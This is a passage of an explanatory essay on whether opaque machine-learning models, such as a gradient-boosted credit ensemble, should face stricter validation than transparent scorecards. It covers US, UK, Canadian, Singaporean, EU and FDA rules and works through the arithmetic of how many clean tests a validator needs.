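# Should opaque learned systems face stricter validation than comparable transparent ones?

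## What opacity, validation and "stricter" mean

Validation is independent checking, before and during use, that a system is fit for a stated purpose. Banks validate the models that predict which borrowers will default, and hospitals and courts face the same task with software that estimates a patient's or a defendant's risk. Many of these systems are learned, meaning that a training procedure fits the rule to past cases instead of a programmer writing it. Reviewers can read some of these rules in full, but they cannot follow others, either because the rules have thousands of interacting steps or because a vendor's licence keeps them hidden. People disagree about whether that difference alone justifies stricter checks. Supporters worry that tests will miss faults that someone reading the rule might catch. Critics suspect that the demand reflects discomfort with newer methods more than any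 extra risk.

### A scorecard and an ensemble

Suppose a bank must choose between two models for personal loans, both invented here for the sake of argument. Each estimates the probability that an applicant will default within two years. The scorecard is a logistic regression on 12 variables, such as income, existing debt and missed payments in the past year. The ensemble is a gradient-boosted model with several hundred inputs from the applicant's credit file. The bank tests both on the same held-out loans, meaning loans that it kept out of the training data, and they come out level, with an AUC of 0.84 each. (AUC, the area under the ROC curve, measures how well a model ranks defaulters above non-defaulters. A value of 0.5 is no better than a random pick, and 1 is perfect.)

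Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, set out the arithmetic behind both kinds of model. The scorecard multiplies each of the applicant's 12 values by a fixed weight and adds a constant:

z = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₁₂x₁₂

It then converts the total into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A total of −2.2 converts to a 10% chance of default. If the weight on a missed payment is 0.7, one missed payment raises the total to −1.5 and the probability to 18%. This multiplies the odds of default by e^0.7, or about 2, whatever the applicant's other eleven values are.

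The ensemble consists of, say, 500 small decision trees. Each tree sorts the applicant through a few yes-or-no splits (card balance above 60% of the limit, a new account in the last six months) to a leaf, which carries a small positive or negative number. The model adds the 500 numbers and converts the sum into a probability with the same formula as the scorecard. Training adds trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones, with a penalty on extra leaves.

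Anyone who has the file can redo this sum for a single applicant. It is harder for a reviewer to work out what a missed payment does in general, because it may appear in dozens of trees, and its effect in each depends on the other splits there. With 16 leaves to a tree, the reviewer has 8,000 numbers to keep track of. The software reports how heavily the model relies on each variable, but Schwartz and colleagues point out that those measures do not show whether a higher value raises or lowers the predicted risk.

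The scorecard is a transparent system, meaning that a competent reviewer can read and follow its whole rule. The ensemble is opaque because the people who must judge it cannot follow how it gets from input to output.

### Where opacity comes from

Complexity is only one source of opacity. Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources in 2016, and *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) restates them. A company or state may keep a system secret, the reviewer may lack the skill to read it, or the algorithm may process information so differently from human reasoning that even a skilled reviewer cannot understand it.

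The remedies differ. An owner can end secrecy by disclosing the formula, and a bank that lacks the skill to understand a model can hire a statistician. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) recounts a similar distinction by the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, between complexity that a court can overcome by calling an expert and the "natural opacity" of some deep learning methods, which an expert cannot resolve for the court. Even people who understand the method may still find a system opaque because, as *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) observes, it has too many nodes and weights to go through in full.

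Opacity therefore depends partly on the reviewer. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a philosophical paper on simulations and machine learning, calls opacity "perspectival" when it holds only for some users. A loan officer who knows no statistics may find the scorecard as baffling as the ensemble. That seems a poor reason to hold the scorecard to a stricter standard, though, since the problem is the choice of reviewer. A standard for models should assume a competent reviewer, which leaves complexity and secrecy as the sources of opacity to consider.

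Secrecy can make even a simple system opaque. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, scores the risk that a person will be arrested again. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, notes that experts designed it by hand, without a standard machine-learning algorithm, and that its documentation suggests it would be interpretable if the owner published it. The owner treats it as a trade secret, so nobody outside can check the calculation in an individual case, according to *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018). Such checks matter because the score draws on more than 130 factors. Rudin calculates that if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all forms will contain at least one error.

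Rudin compares COMPAS with a rule that a learning algorithm called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida. The rule predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its error rates on the Broward data are similar to those of COMPAS. COMPAS is opaque although it was built by hand, while the learned rule is transparent. "Learned" and "opaque" are therefore separate properties, and a standard aimed at one will miss some systems that have the other.

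Owners usually defend secrecy by citing trade secrets or the danger that people will game a published rule. New York City gives both reasons for not disclosing how its school admissions lottery combines priority rules with random numbers. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue against taking such claims at face value, because whoever runs a decision system may also gain from hiding its faults. They add that gaming can occur only if the rule relies on loose proxies for what it is meant to measure, applicants can change their values on those proxies and find it worthwhile to do so, and the change leaves their true eligibility the same. An applicant who starts paying on time after learning that missed payments count is not gaming the rule, because their true eligibility has improved too.

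An owner can disclose a system to a validator without disclosing it to applicants, competitors or the public. Where a licence is the only obstacle, the obvious step is to demand access, and to require extra testing if the owner refuses. The ensemble is harder to deal with because it stays opaque after its owner has disclosed everything.

### Interpretability and explainability

A reviewer who cannot follow a model may still get some account of what it did. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, therefore distinguishes interpretability from explainability. Interpretability is the extent to which a human can understand the model's inner workings, and explainability is the extent to which someone can explain its output to a human. Usage is not settled. The paper notes that the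 US standards body NIST does the reverse, linking explainability to "how" questions and interpretability to "why" questions.

Under the institute's definitions, an interpretable model is also explainable, but the reverse does not always hold. The scorecard is both, since its weights are the explanation. The ensemble has little interpretability but some explainability, because a separate method can explain its output afterwards, which is called post hoc explanation. SHAP, the best-known of these methods in credit scoring, divides a score among the inputs by averaging how much each one shifts the score when added to different combinations of the others. The bank could then tell a declined applicant that card balances contributed most, though such explanations can misstate what the model computed.

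Both properties come in degrees. An explainable boosting machine, one of the models that Schwartz and colleagues test, replaces each of the scorecard's fixed weights with a curve, which a reviewer can plot and inspect one variable at a time. A developer can also constrain an otherwise opaque ensemble so that predicted risk never falls as missed payments rise, though the rest of the model stays opaque. Even a model with a simple formula can be hard to understand. Anyone can read the individual weights of a logistic regression on 400 overlapping variables, but few people could take them in together. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect a supervisor's verdict on explainability to be something like "yes, to a certain extent", with the acceptable level depending on the use. Any rule that applies only to opaque systems therefore has to specify how opaque a system must be before the rule applies.

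### The parts of validation

In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on managing models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) divides validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring.

Conceptual soundness concerns the model's design, assumptions and data. A validator can check whether each of the scorecard's 12 weights makes sense. If a weight implied that higher income raises the risk of default, the validator would look for a coding error or a quirk in the sample. The ensemble has no such list of weights. The validator can still examine where the data came from, how the developers handled missing values and what tests they ran. The Federal Reserve also accepts that interpretability measures or comparison with other models may be more practical than a review of theory. But the validator does not read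 most of the rule that will decide who gets a loan.

Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what later happened. If the bank lends to 1,000 people whom the model put at 10% risk, about 100 of them should default. The check works the same way for both models, and for both it leaves out the applicants the bank turned away, because the bank never learns whether they would have repaid.

Monitoring means checking whether the model still performs as expected once products, customers or markets change. The bank can also monitor both models, although the ensemble has several hundred inputs to watch and the scorecard has 12.

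Opacity therefore mainly weakens one part of validation. Anyone arguing for stricter treatment has to show that the missing part matters and that whatever the bank does instead would make up for it.

### Three meanings of "stricter"

People who call for stricter validation of opaque models may be asking for quite different things.

People who call for stricter validation may want a higher performance threshold. The bank could require an AUC of 0.82 from the scorecard and 0.86 from the ensemble, or require the ensemble to beat the scorecard by some margin. Rudin tentatively proposes a rule of this type for certain high-stakes decisions, which would bar anyone from deploying a black box where an interpretable model performs as well. That rule would exclude the ensemble, since the two models perform equally well.

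Stricter validation may mean requiring more evidence that a model meets the same threshold. Suppose a bank requires 95% confidence that a transparent scorecard reaches 0.82, but 99% confidence that an opaque ensemble does. Both measured 0.84. If the standard error is 0.01, the scorecard's lower bound is about 0.824 and it passes, while the ensemble's is about 0.817 and it fails. If the ensemble still measured 0.84 when tested on twice as many loans, the standard error would shrink to about 0.007 and its lower bound would rise to about 0.824, so it would pass without performing any better. The bank could also require other kinds of evidence, such as results from a recession or repeat tests by an outside party.

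Or they may want tighter conditions on use. The bank could approve the ensemble only for loans under $5,000, send its refusals to a human underwriter, or install a circuit breaker that halts it when its outputs move outside a set range.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues discuss measures of all three types for banks. They would consider allowing a complex model that falls short on explainability if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler ones. They also suggest frequent stability testing. When a model is used to calculate a bank's capital requirement, they suggest limiting the model to certain exposures or setting an output floor, a minimum that the requirement cannot fall below whatever the model's result.

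Someone can accept one of these demands and reject the others. One person might want more evidence because 0.84 on held-out loans is weaker evidence when nobody has read the rule behind it. The same person might still want an equal threshold, since a bad loan does the same harm whichever model approved it. Another might be satisfied with the tests but want a higher threshold because declined applicants get poorer reasons from the ensemble. More testing would not fix that drawback, but better performance might outweigh it. A third might think the threshold fair and the testing as thorough as the data allow, but want to cap the size of loans until the bank has loans from a recession to test on. A critic can reject all three demands on the ground that two models with the same results deserve the same treatment.

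### Why the models must be comparable

The bank's models are comparable because they have the same task, use and measured performance. Real pairs often differ. Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, built credit card default models from the records of just over 600,000 US applicants. Their logistic regression used 44 inputs and had an AUC of 0.820, while their gradient-boosted model used 652 inputs and had an AUC of 0.871.

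A lender that turns down the more accurate opaque model will lend to more people who default, refuse more people who would have repaid, or both. It must decide how many of these errors to accept in exchange for a rule it can read. The lender could choose the opaque model even if opacity is a real drawback, so its choice is weak evidence about whether opacity by itself warrants stricter validation. Comparing models that perform equally well removes this trade-off.

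The size of the gap is also open to some doubt. In Blattner and Spiess's study, the boosted model had many more inputs as well as a different form, and the team tuned it with an automated search but set up the simpler models by manual trial and error. A small neural network, though opaque, did worse (0.802) than the logistic regression on the same 44 inputs. Using data from the lender Lending Club, Schwartz and colleagues found that interpretable models with only 10 inputs performed comparably to a boosted model with the full set, although the interpretable models were more flexible than a plain logistic regression. Rudin maintains that opaque and interpretable models often show no significant difference in performance on structured data with meaningful variables.

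The same uncertainty exists outside lending. Cohen, Snow and Szpruch (2021), in *Black-box model risk in finance*, describe a test of methods for hedging stock options in which a fixed adjustment to a textbook formula beat 14 of 16 models, including every neural network, when traders rebalanced daily. The test left out transaction costs and covered a single period, so the authors ask for more tests before anyone generalises. Still, a bank that wants to know whether its opaque model is worth using has to build a challenger model, a second and usually simpler model used to measure what the proposed one adds.

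When two models perform equally well, a bank should often just use the transparent one. But the opaque model may be cheaper to run or already in service, and for some tasks no transparent model of similar performance exists, so a validator still has to decide what to require of the opaque one. "Equal" also means equal only on the loans the bank tested. The scorecard and the ensemble could both have an AUC of 0.84 and still be wrong about different people, or their performance could diverge in the next recession.

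## How validators and regulators treat opaque models now

Bank regulators in the United States expect a bank to rate the risk of each model it uses and to check the riskier ones more strictly. They have no separate rulebook for opaque models, so when an opaque model gets stricter checks, it is usually because the bank rated it as riskier.

### The US guidance of April 2026

For 15 years the main US guidance was SR 11-7, a 2011 supervisory letter from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, which divides validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and monitoring. The law firm Davis Polk describes the new approach as more principles-based.

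Under SR 26-2, a model's risk depends on its inherent risk and its materiality. Inherent risk comes from the model's own assumptions, complexity, input quality and data limits, and the Federal Reserve states that it rises with complexity and with the number of assumptions, or how critical they are. Materiality depends on how the bank uses the model, and it combines exposure with purpose. Exposure is how much the bank's decisions depend on the output, which the bank can measure, for instance by the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is a matter of judgement, but a model that helps the bank meet a regulatory requirement or manage its financial exposures generally counts as riskier than one that does neither.

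The agencies want testing to be "commensurate with model complexity and materiality", so a complex model used on a large portfolio should get the most testing. If the bank deems a model immaterial, it may only need to keep the model on a list, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material. Even a sound and accurate model can carry high risk if someone uses it for the wrong purpose.

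The personal-loan ensemble has little theory for a validator to review, so the bank would use the substitutes that the agencies accept, interpretability measures and benchmarking. The interpretability measures that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list include two kinds of chart. An accumulated local effects plot shows how the average prediction changes as one input changes, so the validator could see whether predicted risk rises with each missed payment or falls at some point. Individual conditional expectation plots show a separate curve for each applicant, which can reveal a group for whom the effect is reversed even when the average looks sensible. Benchmarking could mean scoring the same loans with the 12-variable scorecard and reviewing the applicants whose predicted risk differs most between the two models.

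The 2011 guidance allowed something similar in a narrower case. A bank that bought a vendor's model without full information about it might have to rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs and watching the output) and on benchmarking. SR 26-2 offers substitutes for any model where a review of theory is less practical. The agencies set no minimum, so a bank has to decide how many measures to use and how much disagreement with a benchmark is too much. The agencies also do not claim that the substitutes reveal as much as reading the model's rule would.

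Some readable models get extra attention too. When a model's design relies substantially on expert judgement, the agencies recommend checking that judgement with quantitative outcomes analysis. This advice would cover a scorecard whose weights came from a committee of loan officers, but mostly not the ensemble, because a training procedure set its numbers.

The agencies describe SR 26-2 as guidance without enforceable standards and expect it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to a breach of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. A large bank that approved the ensemble after a cursory review would therefore risk action from them mainly if the loans went bad or the refusals were unlawful.

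The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance, also rescinded the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models and the model risk booklet in its handbook for examiners. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the booklet, dated August 2021, directed examiners to assess whether a bank's model ratings took explainability into account. It also called for a decision on whether the level of explainability suited the use when a model's conceptual soundness was hard to evaluate. SR 26-2 mentions interpretability measures only as an option, so US guidance on predictive models now contains less about opacity than it did in 2025.

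### Complexity is not the same as opacity

SR 26-2 lists complexity, but not opacity, as a factor in inherent risk. The two often occur together, as they do in the ensemble, but a bank will also encounter models with only one of them.

Suppose a vendor sells the bank a 12-variable scorecard but keeps the weights secret, so nobody at the bank can read the rule. The model is simple, so complexity doesn't raise its rating, and secrecy doesn't raise it either. The agencies cover this case in their guidance on vendor products. They acknowledge that a bank may not receive the code, data or methodology, but they still expect it to understand the model's design, development data and performance, even though secrecy makes this harder.

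The reverse case might be a bank's interest-rate risk model with thousands of lines of documented formulas for how depositors and mortgage borrowers behave. A competent team with enough time can follow all of it. But the model is complex and relies on many assumptions, so under SR 26-2 its inherent risk could be at least as high as the ensemble's.

It is sensible to count complexity because a model with more parts has more places for a mistake, and more combinations of inputs than any test set will contain. Complexity makes faults more likely, and this applies equally to the documented formulas and to the trees. If opacity adds a risk of its own, because faults that a reader would have noticed go unnoticed, the US rating captures that risk only to the extent that complexity is correlated with opacity.

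The agencies also leave "complexity" undefined. A bank could count inputs, fitted parameters or interactions between variables, and each measure would rank models differently. Blattner and Spiess's small neural network and logistic regression used the same 44 inputs, so they would be equally complex by that measure but far apart if the bank counted interactions. A validator uneasy about machine learning could label the network complex without giving a further reason, and SR 26-2 provides no way to check whether the label is right.

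### Rules in other countries

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks, closed part of this gap in the model risk principles it issued in May 2023. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that the PRA names lack of explainability as one source of model complexity. A British bank could therefore give the vendor's secret scorecard a higher complexity score, even though its formula has only 12 terms.

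The PRA describes explainability as the degree to which people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. This measures how well the model can be described in ordinary language, not whether a competent reviewer can follow it. A statistician might understand a logistic regression with interaction terms in a few minutes and still struggle to describe it to a branch manager. Taken literally, the PRA's wording could raise the rating of some transparent models as well.

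Canada's banking and insurance supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), published its final Guideline E-23 on model risk in September 2025. It takes effect on 1 May 2027, and it too ties the depth of the checks to a risk rating. In the draft that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed, OSFI went further than the other supervisors by expecting validators to make sure that relevant stakeholders can understand the model. Under that expectation, opacity can do more than raise the risk rating, because a validator could find the ensemble accurate and stable and still have to record a failure if stakeholders can't understand it.

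Singapore has chosen to regulate AI as a distinct category. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025, according to Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026). It issued the final version on 7 October 2026. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that the guidelines cover all financial institutions and all AI technologies, and that institutions are to apply them in proportion to risk.

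The Monetary Authority of Singapore's (MAS) guidelines on AI risk management are not yet in force. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the requirements on oversight and risk management systems take effect on 7 October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle on 7 October 2028. Financial institutions will also be accountable for AI that third parties develop or run for them, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*, reports that MAS will consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful for AI agents.

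Supervisors differ more sharply on vendor models whose workings are secret. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that Japan's Financial Services Agency accepts that validation may have to rest on the best available information, whereas the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates says a firm must not consider a third-party model fit for purpose unless the firm fully understands it. That is the strictest position in their survey, and adopting it widely would disrupt many firms. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half reported only a partial understanding of the AI technologies they used, because the models came from third parties.

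### The Basel Committee's "black box"

Supervisors objected to opaque models long before banks used much machine learning. In January 2001 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank capital, was consulting on a plan to let banks use their internal ratings of borrowers to calculate how much capital they must hold. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote its warning about a "'black box' that is not well understood by bank personnel", which the committee thought gave no confidence in the rating process or in the estimated probabilities of default.

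The committee was worried about the bank's own staff. Disclosure and some training would meet that objection for a vendor's simple formula, but not for the ensemble. A supervisor also has reason to distrust estimates that a bank cannot defend in its own words, because the bank gains from any model that lowers its capital requirement. A lender choosing between two default models for its own loan decisions has less to gain from inaccurate estimates.

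The capital rules still contain a related test, which requires a model's estimates to be "plausible and intuitive". In 2024 the Dutch central bank and markets authority pointed out that AI models sometimes produce unintuitive results that turn out to be better estimates than those of traditional models. A check on intuitiveness will catch a weight with the wrong sign, but it will also reject a real pattern that nobody had noticed before. A validator looking only at the output cannot tell which has happened.

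### What banks do in practice

What banks do may differ from supervisors' guidance. The best evidence on practice comes from a 2024 MAS review of how a selection of banks managed AI models. MAS published its observations that December as *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management*.

The banks required developers to explain why they had chosen a more complex AI model over a simpler one, and some also required them to build a challenger model. In 2023, the European Banking Authority similarly advised banks to avoid unnecessary complexity. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest comparing complex and simple models across scenarios with substantially different inputs, since a complex model's advantage on ordinary loans might disappear on unusual ones.

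This practice nearly settles the matter for the two personal-loan models before validation starts, because the scorecard is already available as a challenger and performs as well as the opaque model. Stricter validation therefore matters mostly for opaque models that beat their challengers or have no good challenger.

MAS also found that independent validation depended on materiality. Banks sent higher-risk AI to validators outside the development team before deployment, and allowed lighter checks, such as peer review, for the rest. They judged materiality by the AI's impact, its complexity and how far they relied on it without a human involved. SR 26-2, the US guidance, uses the term more narrowly and counts complexity as part of inherent risk, not materiality. A Singaporean bank that sends a model to independent validators because it is material may therefore be doing so partly because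 the model is complex.

The MAS review is good evidence that banks treat complex models more strictly, at least in their written procedures. But MAS chose the banks, and it did not measure whether those with stricter procedures found more faults or lost less money.

Switzerland's financial supervisor, FINMA, reported in 2024 that it examined explainability in more depth where a firm had to justify decisions to investors, clients, employees, auditors or FINMA itself. In those cases it looked at what drove the application's results and how the application behaved under different conditions. Under this approach, a model that ranks loan applicants would get a closer look than an equally opaque one that forecasts how much cash to load into ATMs, because applicants ask the lender for reasons.

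### Why ratings make explainability matter most where it is missing

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that when banks rate models by risk, the guidelines "somewhat ironically" make explainability more relevant for the models that lack it. A bank typically considers how material the use is, how complex the model is, how uncertain its inputs and assumptions are, and how it might affect customers. An opaque model in an important use will therefore probably get a high rating, which means that the requirements on models are applied to it more often and more intensively. Several of those requirements depend on understanding the model. Developers must document its theory, assumptions and logic. Under many of the guidelines, the board and senior managers must know enough to challenge it. Under the 2011 US guidance, the business staff who used a model were supposed to be able to question its assumptions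 when its outputs looked wrong.

A bank can reasonably examine a model more closely because its faults are harder to see, just as a hospital watches an unconscious patient more closely because the patient cannot report pain. But the extra work helps little if it repeats the kind of review that the model's opacity has already made ineffective. A validator who spends twice as long reading the ensemble's 8,000 leaf values will learn little more about it, while testing it on twice as many loans narrows the margin of error by a predictable amount. SR 26-2 lets a bank direct the extra effort towards tests, because it accepts substitutes for a review of theory. The Emirati rule on third-party models does not allow this. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose limited waivers from explainability requirements as part of the solution.

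The British approach can count opacity twice. Poor explainability raises a model's rating, and the higher rating then brings closer scrutiny of whether users can understand the model. A bank could defend either step alone, but together they may penalise one weakness more heavily than anyone intended.

If a supervisor requires every credit model to be explainable, whatever its type, a scorecard meets the requirement at once, while an ensemble's developers need weeks of work with SHAP and may still fall short. Whether the ensemble faces a stricter standard depends on whether one compares the rule applied to each model or the work needed to meet it.

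### Rating the two credit models

An invented rating scheme, based on elements of SR 26-2, shows where the treatment of the two credit models would differ. The bank scores each of the four sources of inherent risk from 1 (low) to 3 (high) and adds the scores. Materiality is high if the model decides on more than $500 million of loans, which it does here because the bank has $2 billion of personal loans. The third model is the vendor's secret scorecard, which performs as well as the other two.

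| Source of inherent risk | Bank's scorecard | Ensemble | Vendor's secret scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Complexity | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Quality of inputs | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Limits of the data | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 8 | 6 |

The ensemble does better on assumptions because its trees allow the effect of a missed payment on the odds to vary between applicants, whereas the scorecard's fixed weights make it the same for everyone. The ensemble does worse on inputs because it has several hundred, any of which may contain errors. All three models score 2 for the limits of the data, since they were built on data that includes no recession and none of the applicants the bank turned away.

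High-materiality models with a total of 6 or less get the bank's standard treatment, which is an independent validation before use and another every two years. Those with a total of 7 or more get enhanced treatment, which involves a validation every year, a challenger model and extra tests on unusual loans. The two scorecards get the standard treatment and the ensemble gets the enhanced one. The bank requires more evidence for the ensemble but does not set a higher performance threshold.

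Under the British wording, the bank counts the poor explainability of the vendor's model towards complexity. This raises the model's complexity score from 1 to 3 and its total to 8. The ensemble's total stays at 8 because it already had the maximum complexity score. Among these three models, adding explainability to the rating therefore raises the score of the one that is opaque through secrecy but not the one that is opaque through complexity.

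If the bank first tries the models on $5 million of loans, materiality is low, and all three need only monitoring, however opaque they are.

The outcome depends heavily on numbers the bank picked. If enhanced treatment began at 9 instead of 7, the ensemble and the scorecards would get the same checks. The weights matter less in this example, because the bank would have to weight assumptions three times as heavily as the other sources for its own scorecard and the ensemble to score the same, at 10 each. SR 26-2 sets no weights or cut-offs, so two banks with identical models and portfolios could both follow it in good faith, and only one of them might treat the ensemble more strictly.

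### Rating by consequences

SR 26-2 does not cover the most opaque systems that a bank is likely to use. The agencies excluded generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which takes actions such as sending a payment, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". They left each bank to determine suitable controls through its own risk management, and announced plans for a request for information on banks' use of AI. An OCC report, described in Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*, lists "lack of explainability" among the challenges of more advanced forms of AI.

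In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework meant mainly for those excluded systems. The announcement, *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), follows a presidential executive order in using "super intelligence" for what earlier US documents called artificial intelligence. In the framework, the OCC (2026) suggests that a bank may classify a system by the potential consequences of failure, how much agency the bank has given it and the degree of human oversight, "rather than the technical sophistication" of the system. The OCC notes that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

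On that principle the scorecard and the ensemble would belong in the same class, because they make the same decisions about the same applicants and neither has more freedom to act. But according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), explainability is still among the factors a bank may consider in assessing a use, along with reversibility, autonomy and the sensitivity of the data. The law firm also reports that the part on compliance mentions opacity, which can make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a breach of the rules. The framework creates no new expectations for banks, so examiners can decide how much weight to give either point.

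The two US texts therefore rate systems differently. The one for predictive models counts complexity but not explainability, while the one for generative and agentic systems plays down sophistication and counts explainability. Playing down sophistication makes some sense for agents, because the damage they can do depends heavily on their permissions. A drafting assistant with a trillion parameters cannot send money to the wrong account if it has no access to payments. But two agents with identical permissions may differ in how likely they are to fail, and a rating based only on consequences would be the same for both.

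That likelihood is also harder to check for generative systems. MAS observed in its 2024 review that some of their newer uses have no readily available correct answers to test against, and that few established methods exist for explaining their outputs. A validator who learns little from the credit ensemble's design can at least wait to see who defaults, but there may be no equivalent outcome for a system that summarises customer complaints.

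### Two rules outside banking

US medical device law makes a form of transparency a condition for exempting some software from regulation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed certain software that supports clinical decisions from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must work with medical information but not analyse medical images or signals, and it must support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. For this last condition, guidance that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised in January 2026 recommends giving clinicians a plain-language account of the software's logic or methods, the data behind it and the results of its validation.

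Two equally accurate programs that advise doctors on whether to prescribe a statin could be regulated differently. One adds up points for age, blood pressure and cholesterol and displays the sum, so it could qualify for the exemption. The other is a neural network that displays only its recommendation, so it would fail the last condition and count as a device. Opacity thus determines whether the FDA reviews the software at all. The agency sorts devices into classes by the level of control they need, so riskier devices face a more demanding review.

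Congress was relying on the doctor as a safeguard, on the view that the regulator does not need to intervene if the doctor can check the reasoning. This argument is coherent, but it assumes that doctors who can check a recommendation will do so and will notice the bad ones. The condition also applies to the recommendation more than to the model. A program might display the patient's test results and the relevant clinical guideline clearly enough for a doctor to judge its advice, even if nobody could follow the calculation that produced it. Even a short points score would fail the condition if the vendor hid the points.

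The European Union's AI Act sets its scope by technology. It applies to AI systems, which it defines partly by their capacity to infer from inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on that definition exclude simple prediction systems whose performance a basic statistical rule can achieve, such as one that forecasts a shop's sales for next week from the average of past weeks.

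It is less clear whether the bank's scorecard counts as an AI system. One passage of the guidelines gives linear and logistic regression as examples of well-established optimisation methods, and excludes systems used to improve or approximate such methods. Elsewhere the Commission treats supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, as a typical AI technique, and a logistic regression fitted to past loans learns in this way. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

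Whether the scorecard counts as an AI system matters because the Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The ensemble would have to meet its requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. If the scorecard is not an AI system, it would face none of these requirements, although it refuses loans to the same kinds of people and makes just as many mistakes. SR 26-2 excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, but a logistic regression is plainly a statistical model and is therefore covered. An American bank would have to rate both models before deciding how hard to check them. A European lender might avoid the Act's requirements by choosing the scorecard. This would do borrowers no harm if the two models really are equally good, but some harm if the scorecard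 is worse.

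## The argument that less understanding calls for more testing

US guidance lets a bank substitute other checks for a review of a model's theory, but it does not say how much extra testing would make up for the missing review. People who want stricter checks on opaque models usually argue as follows:

1. A validator's confidence in a model comes from inspecting it and from testing it.
2. Opacity removes most of what inspection would have contributed.
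3. The bank should be equally confident in any two models before it puts them to the same use.
4. So the opaque model needs more testing than the transparent one.

This argument supports more evidence, but not a higher performance threshold. If the bank tolerates one absurd score in 1,000 from its scorecard, it should tolerate the same rate from the ensemble and ask for better proof that the ensemble meets it.

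The argument also assumes that inspection and testing are interchangeable. They are for some faults, and for those a bank can calculate how many tests would replace inspecting the model.

### How many clean tests are enough

The calculation requires a fault with a clear pass or fail, such as a risk score that moves in the wrong direction. Ordinary prediction errors are unsuitable because both of the bank's models make them all the time. To test for a wrong-way score, the bank takes a real application, adds one missed payment, scores it again and records a failure if the predicted risk falls. Suppose the bank will accept failures in at most one application in 1,000.

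The scorecard needs almost no testing for this fault. It gives each missed payment a positive weight, 0.7, so another missed payment raises the predicted risk for any applicant. The bank would only need to check that its software applies the formula correctly.

For the ensemble, the bank has to sample. If the ensemble fails on a proportion p of applications, it passes one randomly chosen test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For confidence c that the true failure rate is below p, the bank runs enough tests that a model failing at rate p would pass them all with a probability of at most 1 − c. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − c gives

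n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

With p = 0.001 and c = 95%, this is −2.9957 divided by −0.0010005, or 2,994.2, so the bank needs 2,995 tests without a failure. It would need 4,603 for 99% confidence, and 29,956 to show at 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000. As a rule of thumb, 95% confidence requires about 3/p tests without a failure.

A computer can score 2,995 altered applications in seconds, so the ensemble's opacity adds very little to the bank's work in testing for this fault. Making sure the tests are sound is harder. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective on their earlier work on safety-critical software, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that cheap computing has made very long test runs feasible. As a result, more of the remaining doubt concerns the test equipment and the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether an output is correct. For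 example, several of the ensemble's inputs may depend on missed payments. If the tester changes one and forgets the others, all 2,995 tests will describe applicants who could not exist.

The tests must also be independent. A bank that took all its applications from one branch in one month would have weaker evidence than the formula implies. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that an assessor's confidence can eventually fall even as clean results accumulate, if the assessor allows for correlation between tests, has little other evidence and always adopts the most pessimistic view consistent with the data.

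### Giving credit for inspection

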